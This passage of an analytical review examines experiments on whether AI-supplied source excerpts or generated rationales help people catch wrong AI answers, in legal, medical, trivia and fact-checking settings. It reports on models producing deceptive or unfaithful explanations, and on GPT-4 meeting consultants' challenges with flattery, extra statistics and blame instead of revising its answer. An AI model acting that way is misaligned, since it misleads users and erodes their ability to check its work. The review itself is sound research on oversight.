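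Chanda and colleagues propose the experiment that would help most. It would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, only match the topic, or contradict them, and would include answers with no passages. Until someone runs it, the best guess is that perceived support causes part of the 57-point gap in RSR, since a passage that physicians had read and found adequate would likely do something to change their minds. But the gap probably overstates the effect, because the physicians who saw support likely include more who were unsure to begin with.

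### Law students reviewing debt cases

Worledge and colleagues tested their tool for reviewing uncontested debt cases with 66 law students who were new to this kind of work. After 80 minutes of training, a random half of the students reviewed cases with the tool and the other half reviewed them without it. Each student had 12 cases, averaging about 55 pages, and up to ten minutes per case, while the court's own attorneys spend about four. Students decided whether each case met seven legal requirements. The comparison uses 204 case reviews from each group. Three trained research assistants, also law students, had independently annotated every case, and the majority view counted as correct.

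For each part of a requirement, the tool showed a recommendation, an explanation and a source excerpt together. For example, when the question was whether the plaintiff had stated the date of the debtor's last payment, the screen showed the recommendation "Satisfied", a one-sentence explanation giving the date, and the sentence from the complaint that contained it, with a link to the page.

Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement, at roughly 94% versus 88% without it. They also took 25.9% less time, or 12.8 fewer seconds per requirement. Their confidence rose by about two points on a 100-point scale, which could be due to chance.

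The results varied by requirement. In the table, the numbers of defects caught are worked out from the published rates.

| Requirement | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy with tool | Tool alone | Time saved | Defects caught, unaided and with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment proved and within the four-year limit | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% | 29 and 31 of 32 |
| Balance proved as of when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% | 11 and 12 of 14 |
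| Debtor's address proved | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% | 13 and 12 of 19 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt proved | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% | 3 and 3 of 6 |
| Debtor's agreement shown | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% | No defects |
| Sworn declaration included | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% | No defects |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% | 11 and 17 of 18 |

The accuracy gains were statistically significant only for the first three requirements, and the time savings were significant for all except ownership and agreement. The first three all involve searching many pages for a specific fact. So does finding the sworn declaration, but unaided students already scored 97% on that. Tracing ownership takes more reasoning. Comparing the requested amount with the complaint means looking in a known place, and accuracy on that task barely changed.

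The review is meant to catch defects, which are faults in the plaintiff's filing, but most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Across the five requirements with any defects, the published rates imply that unaided students wrongly rejected about 128 valid items and missed 22 defects, compared with about 70 and 14 with the tool. Presumably some unaided students marked a date or an address as missing because they couldn't find it in the file, a problem that a quote with a page link fixes.

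Six of the eight extra defects caught concerned the amount requested. (Worledge and colleagues write that this difference amounts to one or two cases, but an increase from 61% to 94% of 18 defects is six.) Of the eleven cases with a defect serious enough to rule out judgment altogether, unaided students rejected eight and students with the tool rejected nine, a difference too small to mean much.

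### When the court tool was wrong

Catching a defect in a filing is different from catching an AI error, because the tool may have flagged the defect itself. Worledge and colleagues therefore looked separately at the tool's wrong recommendations. Based on the tool's accuracy on each requirement, roughly 100 of the 1,428 recommendations were wrong, or about 7%.

Students overrode most of the wrong recommendations. But students without the tool tended to do slightly better on those items, so the tool led some students into errors they would probably have avoided. The differences were small for every requirement, and right recommendations corrected more mistakes than wrong ones introduced.

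This comparison accounts for mistakes that students would have made without the tool. But students didn't record an answer before seeing the recommendation, so it can't show which of them gave up a right answer, and there is no RSR to compare with the physicians' 64.6%.

### Why the students did better against wrong answers

In both studies, people who had AI answers and excerpts made fewer mistakes on average. In the one that measured time, they also worked faster, mostly when they had to find a fact in a long file. But in both studies, wrong AI answers led some people to abandon right answers or fail to reach them. The students resisted wrong answers more successfully than the physicians, but some of that difference comes from the questions. The students chose between "Satisfied" and "Not Satisfied", so anyone who rejected a wrong recommendation was automatically right. A physician who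 rejected CORA's answer still had to pick the right one from the remaining options.

The students and physicians also used the excerpts to answer different kinds of questions. The students were checking what a document said, and one quoted sentence can settle whether a complaint states a payment date. The tool also split each requirement into parts, separating a statement of the date in the complaint from proof of the date, which had to come from a sworn declaration. A student who doubted a quote could open the page or search the rest of the file. The physicians had to apply general text about a disease to a particular patient, and their instructions forbade looking anything up. If the passage left out the distinguishing feature, they had to rely on their own knowledge.

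Even in the debt cases, a quote can prove that a declaration contains an address, but it can't rule out a contradiction in the other 54 pages. So a court tool could still make a reader less wary, as clause 14.2 did with the lawyer.

Neither study shows how much the excerpts themselves contributed. The court tool displayed a recommendation, a short rationale and quotes together, and Worledge and colleagues compared that package with no assistance. A student who accepted every recommendation unread would have scored about 93%, a point below the average for students who had the quotes to check. In the dermatology study, copying CORA's answer every time would have scored 87.5%, above the 82.6% that physicians achieved after reading the passages. The average gains could therefore have come largely from access to a fairly accurate AI. Measuring what the passages added would require a group that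 saw the same answers without excerpts.

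## When generated reasoning persuades and when it exposes an error

Unlike the excerpt studies, experiments on generated rationales often include a group that sees the AI's answer without any support. Most of these experiments find that reasons make people follow the AI more, whether or not it is right. Two from April 2026, one with university students and one with radiologists, reported that reasons helped people override wrong answers. The student result is fairly convincing, but the radiologist result is weak evidence that reasons help people catch errors.

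### The argument for showing the reasoning

The case for rationales rests on four premises:

1. The text shows the steps that led to the answer.
2. A wrong answer leaves a visible flaw in those steps.
3. The reader can recognise the flaw.
4. The reader looks for it.

The second premise has some support in logic. If every reason in a rationale is true and the answer follows from them, the answer is also true. So the rationale for a wrong answer must contain a false statement or a gap between the reasons and the conclusion, though that flaw may not be visible.

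Nothing on the lawyer's screen shows that "It sets no minimum term" is false. She can at least see from that sentence what to check, which she couldn't from clause 14.2. But if she searches the contract for "minimum term", she finds nothing, because the wording in Schedule 6 is "the third anniversary of the Commencement Date". She could easily take the empty search as confirmation that there is no minimum term.

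Now suppose the rationale had said only, "Clause 14.2 lets either party terminate on 30 days' notice, so the client may leave now." The stated reason is true, but the reasoning has a gap because it doesn't rule out exceptions to that right. A careful lawyer can spot the gap without opening the contract, but she has to open it to learn whether there is an exception.

A reader can sometimes find a gap in reasoning from the text alone, but usually needs outside knowledge or a search to spot a false statement of fact. This difference helps explain why the experiments disagree.

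### Plausible rationales and faithful ones

A rationale is plausible if readers find it convincing. It is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. The first premise requires a faithful rationale, but readers can only judge whether it is plausible.

The reasons a language model gives can differ from what led to its answer because of how it generates text. It produces a few characters at a time, and each addition depends on the text so far. If the answer comes first, the most likely continuation is reasoning that supports it. Reasoning that comes before the answer can influence it, but the answer may also depend on something the reasoning leaves out.

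Suppose the model answered the lawyer's question mainly because most supply contracts in its training data allow early termination. A faithful rationale would read, "Contracts of this kind usually let either party leave on 30 days' notice." She would distrust that immediately, because she asked about this contract, not contracts in general. The rationale she got mentions a termination clause and a notice period, and sounds as if it came from a full review.

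In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) show how easily a model can produce reasons for an answer it has been given. They gave GPT-3, an early large language model, a news headline followed by "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". The model completed both sentences, giving reasons for opposite verdicts on the same headline. Those reasons could not describe how the model reached its verdict, because the researchers had supplied the verdict.

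Models also do this without such prompting. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models' stated reasons did not match the process behind their answers.

An unfaithful rationale can still expose an error. "It sets no minimum term" is false whether or not the model relied on it, and the lawyer can refute it. But if the model overlooked Schedule 6, that same sentence may accurately report the basis for the answer and be just as reassuring, so a faithful rationale can also mislead. When a rationale is unfaithful, however, finding no fault with it is only weak evidence that the model had good grounds for the answer. None of the experiments below measured faithfulness, so they test only whether people notice flaws in the text they see.

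### False headlines with reasons attached

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues first reported the headline experiment in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), as part of a larger experiment with 1,192 members of the American public and 23,840 ratings. Half of the participants judged news headlines and the other half judged trivia. The 2025 version covers only the headlines, with 589 people and 11,780 ratings.

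Each person rated 20 statements on a scale from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After each rating, they saw an AI verdict and could revise their answer. One group saw only "This is true" or "This is false", and the other also saw a reason. About half of the verdicts were wrong. The researchers had picked the most coherent generated explanations, so the experiment tested deceptive explanations at their best.

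A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding reasons made wrong verdicts more persuasive, increasing these effects by another 0.32 and 0.72 points, but most of the change in belief came from the verdict itself.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that false explanations may benefit from novelty and emotional content, as false news does. A simpler possibility is that many people already leaned towards the truth, so honest explanations had less room to change their ratings.

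The experiment also tested whether people notice gaps in reasoning. Danry and colleagues classed an explanation as logically valid if its being true would guarantee a correct verdict. One explanation supported the headline "Newsmax plans expansion to capitalize on Trump support, anger at Fox News" on the grounds that the network had backed Trump and hired his former campaign manager. Both statements could be true even if Newsmax planned no expansion, so the explanation is invalid.

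When the AI called a false headline true, belief was 0.35 points lower if the explanation was invalid than if it was valid. Some participants apparently noticed that the reasons didn't support the verdict. When the AI called a true headline false, validity made no significant difference. Danry and colleagues think it is harder to convince people that something false is true, so the argument has to make logical sense, while a weaker argument may be enough to raise doubt about something true.

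This supports the third premise only for explanations with gaps in their reasoning, because a valid explanation built on a false fact has no gap to notice. Participants saw only a headline and a few sentences, so they had little besides their own memory to check a fact against.

People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were no better at resisting deceptive explanations. Those who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines slightly more when the headlines came with a deceptive explanation, but they rated their own knowledge, so the ratings may reflect confidence more than knowledge.

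The trivia results deserve less weight than the results for headlines because the 2024 version mislabels one of its own examples. It gives "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement and classes the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. The mistake may affect only that item.

### Flawed reasons for a right answer

Sun and colleagues varied the quality of the reasoning directly. They recruited 68 people online and asked each to check six factual claims with the help of an AI answer and a step-by-step rationale. Half of the rationales contained a deliberate flaw. A third of the rationales ended with a confident sentence, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", a third with a hesitant one, and the rest with neither.

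| | Answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Correct rationale | 94% |
| Flawed rationale | 86% |
| Confident sentence added | 96% |
| No such sentence | 91% |
| Hesitant sentence added | 84% |

Changing one sentence about confidence shifted acceptance by 12 percentage points, more than a flaw in the reasoning did, although the sentence contained no information about the claim. It made no significant difference whether the rationale appeared at once, after a delay or only when the person clicked a button.

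However, this experiment doesn't measure how well people catch wrong answers. In the published example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the AI correctly says no in every version. The flawed rationale starts by placing Miami in California and then contradicts itself. Someone who noticed the flaw and still accepted the answer was right to accept it, and most people already know where Miami is.

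The participants' comments suggest that they read the steps. One wrote that a mistake in any step would make them distrust the answer. Participants accepted 86% of the answers with flawed rationales, far more than they would have if everyone had followed that rule. Either they missed many of the flaws, or they noticed them and relied on what they already knew, but the acceptance rates don't show which.

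### Screening proposals for a global health challenge

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested rationales on 228 evaluators doing real screening work. The evaluators made 3,002 decisions on 48 early-stage proposals. One group worked without AI, one saw GPT-4's recommendations to advance or reject each proposal, and one saw recommendations with a written rationale. An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), lists 72 experts and 156 community screeners, so most of the evaluators were not experts.

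Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially recommendations to reject. Evaluators made better decisions with AI than without it, whether they saw only its recommendations or also its rationales. Adding rationales increased agreement further but didn't make decisions any better. Evaluators agreed more when a rationale was more persuasive and when it was consistent across the judging criteria. AI can easily produce a smooth rationale for a wrong recommendation, so smoothness is a poor guide to which recommendations to overrule.

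Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version of the paper with a harsher verdict. It reports that bare recommendations improved decisions but rationales did not, and that rationales suppressed "productive overrides", cases in which an evaluator rightly goes against the AI. Evaluators with rationales wrongly rejected substantially more proposals. The researchers attribute this to persuasive text taking the place of checking, which is a failure of the fourth premise.

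The first version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), reported that rationales swayed evaluators' subjective judgements at every level of expertise.

In this experiment, a rejection counts as "wrong" if an independent expert panel disagreed with it. The panel could be mistaken about which proposals have promise, and no evaluator could look up the answer. A rationale can hardly expose an error when nothing in the proposal or the text settles the question. The published summaries don't give the share of wrong recommendations that each group followed, so the size of the effect on error detection is unknown.

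### Asking the model to defend its answer

A reader who doubts a model's first rationale can ask for further justification. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, from MIT's business school, describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who did this. They used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the replies.

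When the consultants questioned a recommendation, the replies typically gave more statistics to support it. If they pushed further, the replies added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but kept the original conclusion. With continued questioning, the replies used a wider mix of arguments and claims to credibility. One reply put the blame on the consultant: "I apologize for the confusion — it seems you did not provide any financial data". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* also reports that the replies included large amounts of unrequested data.

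This makes sense because the model's original answer is part of the conversation and influences each new reply. If the lawyer asks, "Are you sure there is no minimum term?", she may get a longer account of clause 14.2. Unless the new reply contains something she can check against the contract, she only has more of the material she was already unsure about. Walsh advises checking facts outside the chat.

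But the study is weak evidence that challenging a model leads people to accept errors. Walsh doesn't say how many wrong recommendations the consultants accepted, or how they would have done without challenging the model. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants, and the 72 who tried to check the model's output may be a subset of them. Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that the study used a model from 2023 and doubts that the task has a correct answer. If there isn't one, a model that defends a reasonable choice isn't necessarily misleading anyone.

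### What happened in the radiology trial

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, reported the best-known result in favour of rationales. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. The radiologists all diagnosed the same 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz, each with a short description and one or two scans. They typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list, and had no time limit.

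A control group worked without AI. The other three groups saw GPT-4's output in one of these formats:

- A near-bare answer gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation, often just repeating details of the case.
- A ranked list gave five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification.
- Step-by-step reasoning led up to a single diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than the model's answer, though that interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians "identify and correct potential errors" in the model's diagnoses.

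Their own figures don't support that conclusion very well:

| | No AI | Near-bare answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | – | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy over no AI (points) | – | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a correct explanation | – | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a wrong explanation | – | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
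| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation | – | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | – | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

(For the ranked list, the accuracy and the rates of following refer to the first diagnosis on the list. The right diagnosis was somewhere on the list in 80% of cases.)

The last row matters most for catching errors. When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with near-bare answers. If the steps had exposed the errors, the step-by-step rate should have been lower. Across all the wrong diagnoses it saw, the near-bare group followed about 28%, slightly fewer than the step-by-step group.

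The published rates allow a rough breakdown of the step-by-step group's 7.2-point advantage, because following a right diagnosis from GPT-4 gives the right answer. Radiologists followed a right diagnosis in about 74% of all assessments in the step-by-step group (340 of 460) and about 67% in the near-bare group (320 of 480). That gap accounts for the whole advantage. Cases in which GPT-4 was wrong contributed about equally to the two groups' scores.

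Part of the gap comes from GPT-4, which diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly with step-by-step reasoning and 15 with the near-bare format. The rest comes from the radiologists, who followed about 92% of its correct diagnoses with the reasoning and 89% without it. This pattern resembles the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, in which highlights helped people take good advice but not resist bad advice.

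Spitzer and colleagues tried to account for the differences in GPT-4's accuracy by adjusting, in one analysis, for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. With step-by-step reasoning, radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high as with the near-bare answer. This suggests that the format itself helped, but the analysis pools right and wrong diagnoses from GPT-4, so the benefit could come entirely from radiologists following good advice more readily.

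In another analysis, Spitzer and colleagues kept only cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy on these cases was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with answers that had little explanation, 95.8% with ranked lists and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. They note that this analysis excludes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference, so it doesn't show that format has no effect.

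It also can't show anything about wrong diagnoses, because GPT-4 was almost certainly right on every case. The percentages fit a set of just eight cases, on which the ranked-list group made ten mistakes in 240 assessments. That group usually followed wrong diagnoses, so even one wrong diagnosis among the eight would probably have led to more than ten mistakes.

Reasoning may still have helped radiologists catch errors, even though these figures don't show it. The four cases that GPT-4 got wrong with step-by-step reasoning were not necessarily the same as the five it got wrong with near-bare answers. If those four were more misleading, an equal rate of following GPT-4 would count in favour of the reasoning. But the 30.4% comes from only 92 decisions on four cases, so a single unusual case could change it a lot. Radiologists also didn't record a diagnosis before seeing GPT-4's, so some of those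 who gave the same wrong diagnosis may have reached it on their own.

The table also shows that, with step-by-step reasoning, radiologists followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was wrong (94.0%) than when it was correct (90.8%), so flaws in the reasoning did not seem to put them off. They may have recognised the disease from the scan and paid little attention to the steps. That would have served them well on those cases, but it would also mean that they weren't using the steps to check the diagnosis, as the argument for rationales assumes.

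Step-by-step reasoning did much better than the ranked list, which radiologists followed 63% to 80% of the time when its first diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five makes people forget that the right answer might not be on it, an effect known from research on how people judge lists of possible faults. This can explain only some of the errors, because the right diagnosis was second on the list in three of the seven cases where the first was wrong.

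The trial therefore gives a good reason to prefer reasoning to a ranked list, but it doesn't show that reasoning exposes errors better than an answer with almost no explanation. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so even the best group would have scored higher by copying its answers.

### Why reasons helped with law-school admission questions

The students' experiment is better evidence that rationales can expose errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports it, along with the experiment with predicted probabilities described earlier. Eighty science and engineering students each answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5 supplied the AI answers, and the researchers chose questions so that six of these were right and four were wrong. Twenty students saw each format.

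| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Generated rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation written by people | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

To correct a wrong AI answer, a student had to reject it and choose the right option. Students who saw generated rationales did this most often, and they were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. They accepted more of its right answers and also corrected more of its wrong ones, so greater acceptance alone can't explain this result.

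The result is still fragile. Each group made 80 decisions about wrong answers. The group shown rationales corrected 38, and the group shown bare answers corrected 22. The strength of the statistical evidence for this difference is unclear because the paper reports the same test statistic for corrections as for accuracy, which looks like a copying error. Even with rationales, participants failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

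Rationales probably worked here for two reasons. One is that a logical reasoning question contains everything needed to answer it. If a rationale misstates the argument or draws a conclusion that doesn't follow, a student can check it against a paragraph on the same screen. People judging headlines had no such text to check against. The lawyer is in between, since she has the contract, but the sentence she needs is ninety pages away.

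The other reason is the prompt, in which the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences about each of the four options, including those it didn't choose. They showed students the output unedited. Students could therefore compare the rationale's case for the AI's answer with its sentences about the correct one, which they couldn't have done if it had argued only for the AI's answer.

The same paper's experiments with visual puzzles used a one-sided prompt that asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain its best choice in three or four lines. As with the LSAT questions, everything needed was on the screen, yet students who saw these rationales corrected the smallest share of wrong answers (the 16.2% mentioned earlier). The differences between formats weren't statistically significant.

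A smaller experiment gave the puzzles to 27 students and separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. Students first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written rationale or a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the answer. The researchers analysed 206 decisions in which the student had initially disagreed with the AI. In the 98 where the AI was wrong, students were right 33 times before seeing the explanation and 33 times after. Across the whole experiment, explanations raised students' confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale but did not improve their accuracy.

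These comparisons can't show that the prompt made the difference, because the puzzles and the LSAT questions also used different models, and it may be hard to match a verbal explanation to a pattern of shapes. In the radiology trial, the ranked list included reasons for several diagnoses, yet it still led radiologists to follow the wrong one. Listing alternatives in order of likelihood may strengthen the case for the one at the top.

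Arguments against the answer might work better than a list of alternatives. Palod and colleagues conclude that their two-sided explanation was the only format that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw it accepted right answers about 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and so did people who saw reasoning traces. A much better test would keep the questions and the model fixed and change only whether the rationale discussed the rejected options.

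## Excerpts and rationales compared directly

Several experiments have tested source material and generated rationales on the same questions, which is fairer than comparing the dermatology study with the radiology trial. None of these experiments recruited domain experts. In most, people who read rationales accepted more wrong answers than people who read source material, but the gap ranges from zero to about 40 percentage points.

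### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

In an early comparison from the summer of 2023, Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each as true or false (*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*). Other crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool people. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

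Five groups of 16 people took part. One saw only the claim. Another also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs from an embedding search. A third saw a one-sided rationale, in which ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, used the same ten paragraphs to judge whether the claim was true and explain why. The fourth saw a two-sided rationale, and the fifth saw both the paragraphs and the one-sided rationale.

People with the paragraphs judged 73% of the claims correctly and people with the rationale 74%, against 59% for those with the claim alone. The rationale was also much quicker to use, at 1.01 minutes per claim against 2.53. On those figures, the rationale looks like the better format. But ChatGPT's verdict was wrong on 22% of the claims, and the results for those look very different:

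| | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Rationale | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided rationale | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and rationale | 87% | 43% |

People who read a wrong rationale agreed with it 65% of the time. The rationale probably accounts for about 14 of those 65 points, since people who saw only the claim also got 51% of these claims wrong.

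People reading the paragraphs did little better than chance on the same claims, partly because both formats relied on the same search. When the search missed a sentence needed to check a claim, neither ChatGPT nor the people reading the paragraphs had it. The search found every necessary sentence for 81.5% of claims. ChatGPT was right on 80.4% of those claims but on only 67.6% of the rest.

When people with only the rationale did overrule a wrong verdict, the most common reason (40.7%) was that ChatGPT had contradicted itself. For example, it rejected the claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Current models probably contradict themselves less often, which would give people fewer chances to catch errors this way.

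The two-sided rationale, with arguments for and against the claim, raised accuracy from 35% to 56% where the ordinary rationale was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where the ordinary rationale was right. ChatGPT sometimes invented a fact to support the weaker side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third all time in wins. The argument against it correctly put him fifth, and the argument for it repeated that he was third. A reader who knew nothing about baseball had no way to choose between them. In other cases both arguments supported the same answer, which revealed the one the model favored.

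People who saw both the paragraphs and the rationale took 2.7 minutes per claim, so showing both saved no time. Where ChatGPT was wrong, they scored 11 points lower than the group that saw only the paragraphs, but with 16 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

The experiment is a flawed test of how people catch wrong AI answers because those who saw only the paragraphs never saw ChatGPT's verdict, so they had no wrong answer to resist. Their 54% measures how well they checked a claim for themselves.

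### Counting the wrong answers that got through

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, avoided this problem by giving everyone an AI answer and varying only what came with it. They recruited 162 members of the American public, 54 for each format. Each person checked 15 AI answers to questions about three news articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it mainly found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

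One group could open the full article. A second saw only the three paragraphs of the article that BM25 ranked highest for the answer. A third saw a generated rationale without the article. The last two rows of the table are derived from the published figures.

| | Full article | Three passages | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Acceptance rate | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
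| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Error detection rate (derived) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected (derived) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, and all three groups were about equally confident. A study that measured only time, overall accuracy and confidence would have concluded that the rationale saves the most time with no clear drawback.

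The derivation takes a few lines. With 30% of the answers wrong:

accuracy = 0.7 × (share of right answers accepted) + 0.3 × (share of wrong answers rejected)

acceptance rate = 0.7 × (share of right answers accepted) + 0.3 × (1 − share of wrong answers rejected)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the right answers and leaves:

error detection rate = (accuracy − acceptance rate + 0.3) / 0.6

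For the rationale group this gives (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 41%. If the share of wrong answers had been 27% or 33%, the three detection rates would have changed by only about three points.

Irons and colleagues chart accuracy on wrong answers separately. On these answers, the rationale group did significantly worse than both other groups, by 1.18 standard deviations compared with the full-article group and 1.78 compared with the passage group. Their statistical tests put the three groups in the same order as the derived rates.

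Out of 100 answers like these, 30 would be wrong. People with rationales would accept about 18 of those, people with the full article 8, and people with passages 6. The small advantage of passages over the full article could be due to chance.

### What the passages cost

People with passages also rejected more right answers. Of the 70 right answers in that same 100, they would reject about 11, against 6 with the full article and 1 with a rationale. Their acceptance rate was significantly lower than the full-article group's. Irons and colleagues speculate that people may have rejected an answer when the three paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm it, which would be a sensible habit. If so, the passage group may have caught some errors through general caution, without noticing a conflict between answer and passage.

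Whether the extra caution is worth it depends on how bad a missed error is and how often the AI is wrong. As before, let accepting a wrong answer be *c* times as bad as rejecting a right one. If 30 of 100 answers are wrong, the weighted errors total roughly 6*c* + 11 with passages and 18*c* + 1 with rationales. Passages are therefore better when *c* is above about 0.8, as it almost always is in legal and medical work.

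Passages have less of an advantage if the AI is more reliable. If only 5 answers in 100 were wrong and people behaved in the same way, those shown passages would catch about two more errors than those shown rationales, but would also reject about 13 more right answers. Passages would then be the better choice only if a missed error were at least six or seven times as bad as a needless rejection. A lawyer might well accept the extra rejections for a termination clause, but perhaps not for a routine index of contract dates. People might also become less suspicious if they met fewer errors, which would change the rates for both formats.

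### A defence presented as a check

A few features of the experiment by Irons and colleagues probably made the gap larger than it would be elsewhere.

The rationales came from a model prompted to "justify why this answer is appropriate". But participants read in their instructions that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, so they had good reason to treat an argument for the answer as an independent second opinion. If someone told the lawyer that another system had checked the contract and agreed that her client could leave, she would reasonably be a little less wary of the answer.

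The trust ratings fit this reading. Participants trusted the three kinds of supporting information about equally. But people who saw rationales rated their trust in the AI that produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those who saw the full article and 4.3 for those who saw passages.

For some wrong answers, the model didn't follow its instructions and explained why the answer was incorrect. The researchers left those rationales in. These rationales must have helped some participants, so participants probably caught fewer than 41% of the wrong answers that the model defended.

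The errors were easy to catch from the passages. The AI's original answers were all correct, so the researchers had the model write "plausible but incorrect" ones. One changed a study's location from Scotland to Alberta, Canada. Nothing in the article supports Alberta, so any passage about the location would expose the error. In the contract case, a similar error would be to say that the client must give 90 days' notice, when the figure in clause 14.2 is 30. Reading the clause would expose that error. It would not expose the lawyer's actual answer as wrong, because that answer agrees with the clause. The 81% is therefore good evidence that excerpts help people catch invented details, but weak evidence about wrong answers that rest on a real passage.

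The researchers also left out responses from people who hadn't opened the supporting information, so the results show what happens once someone looks at a passage or a rationale, but not how many people would open one.

### Links that most people never opened

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) recruited 308 American adults online for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, after a fictional AI called Theta had responded to the question. Theta's answer was right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without three links to web pages, which people could choose whether to look at. Each person saw all eight combinations once, so the experiment can separate the effects of explanations and links.

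| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The detection rates are low because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. The wrong answer often sounded more plausible than the right one, and when people saw only an answer, they accepted wrong ones more often than right ones.

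Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Participants also rated how well the explanations justified the answer, giving those for wrong answers 5.51 out of 7 and those for right answers 5.52. They evidently found almost nothing in the text to distinguish the two. Links raised acceptance of right answers less than explanations did, but they lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10 points. When shown both links and explanations, people accepted the most right answers and caught about as many wrong ones as when they saw only the answer.

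The links led to whole pages, which Kim and colleagues had found to be real, relevant and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Participants rejected wrong answers 37.0% of the time when they opened a link, 24.2% when they left the links closed, and 19.5% when there were no links.

So people who opened a page that probably contained the right answer still accepted Theta's answer nearly two times in three. Finding one fact on a web page takes effort, so a quoted passage might have helped more. Judging from the counts, about 22 of the 49 extra errors people caught with links came in cases where they hadn't opened any. Seeing links may have made people think for longer, as they spent more time on those questions, but these extra catches may also be partly chance.

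Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction that revealed the error. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, followed by population figures of around 213 million for Brazil and around 430 million for the continent. People rejected the wrong answer 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by accident and only on particular questions, so the questions may explain some of the difference. Even so, 30.3% is low given that the explanation on the same screen disproved the answer.

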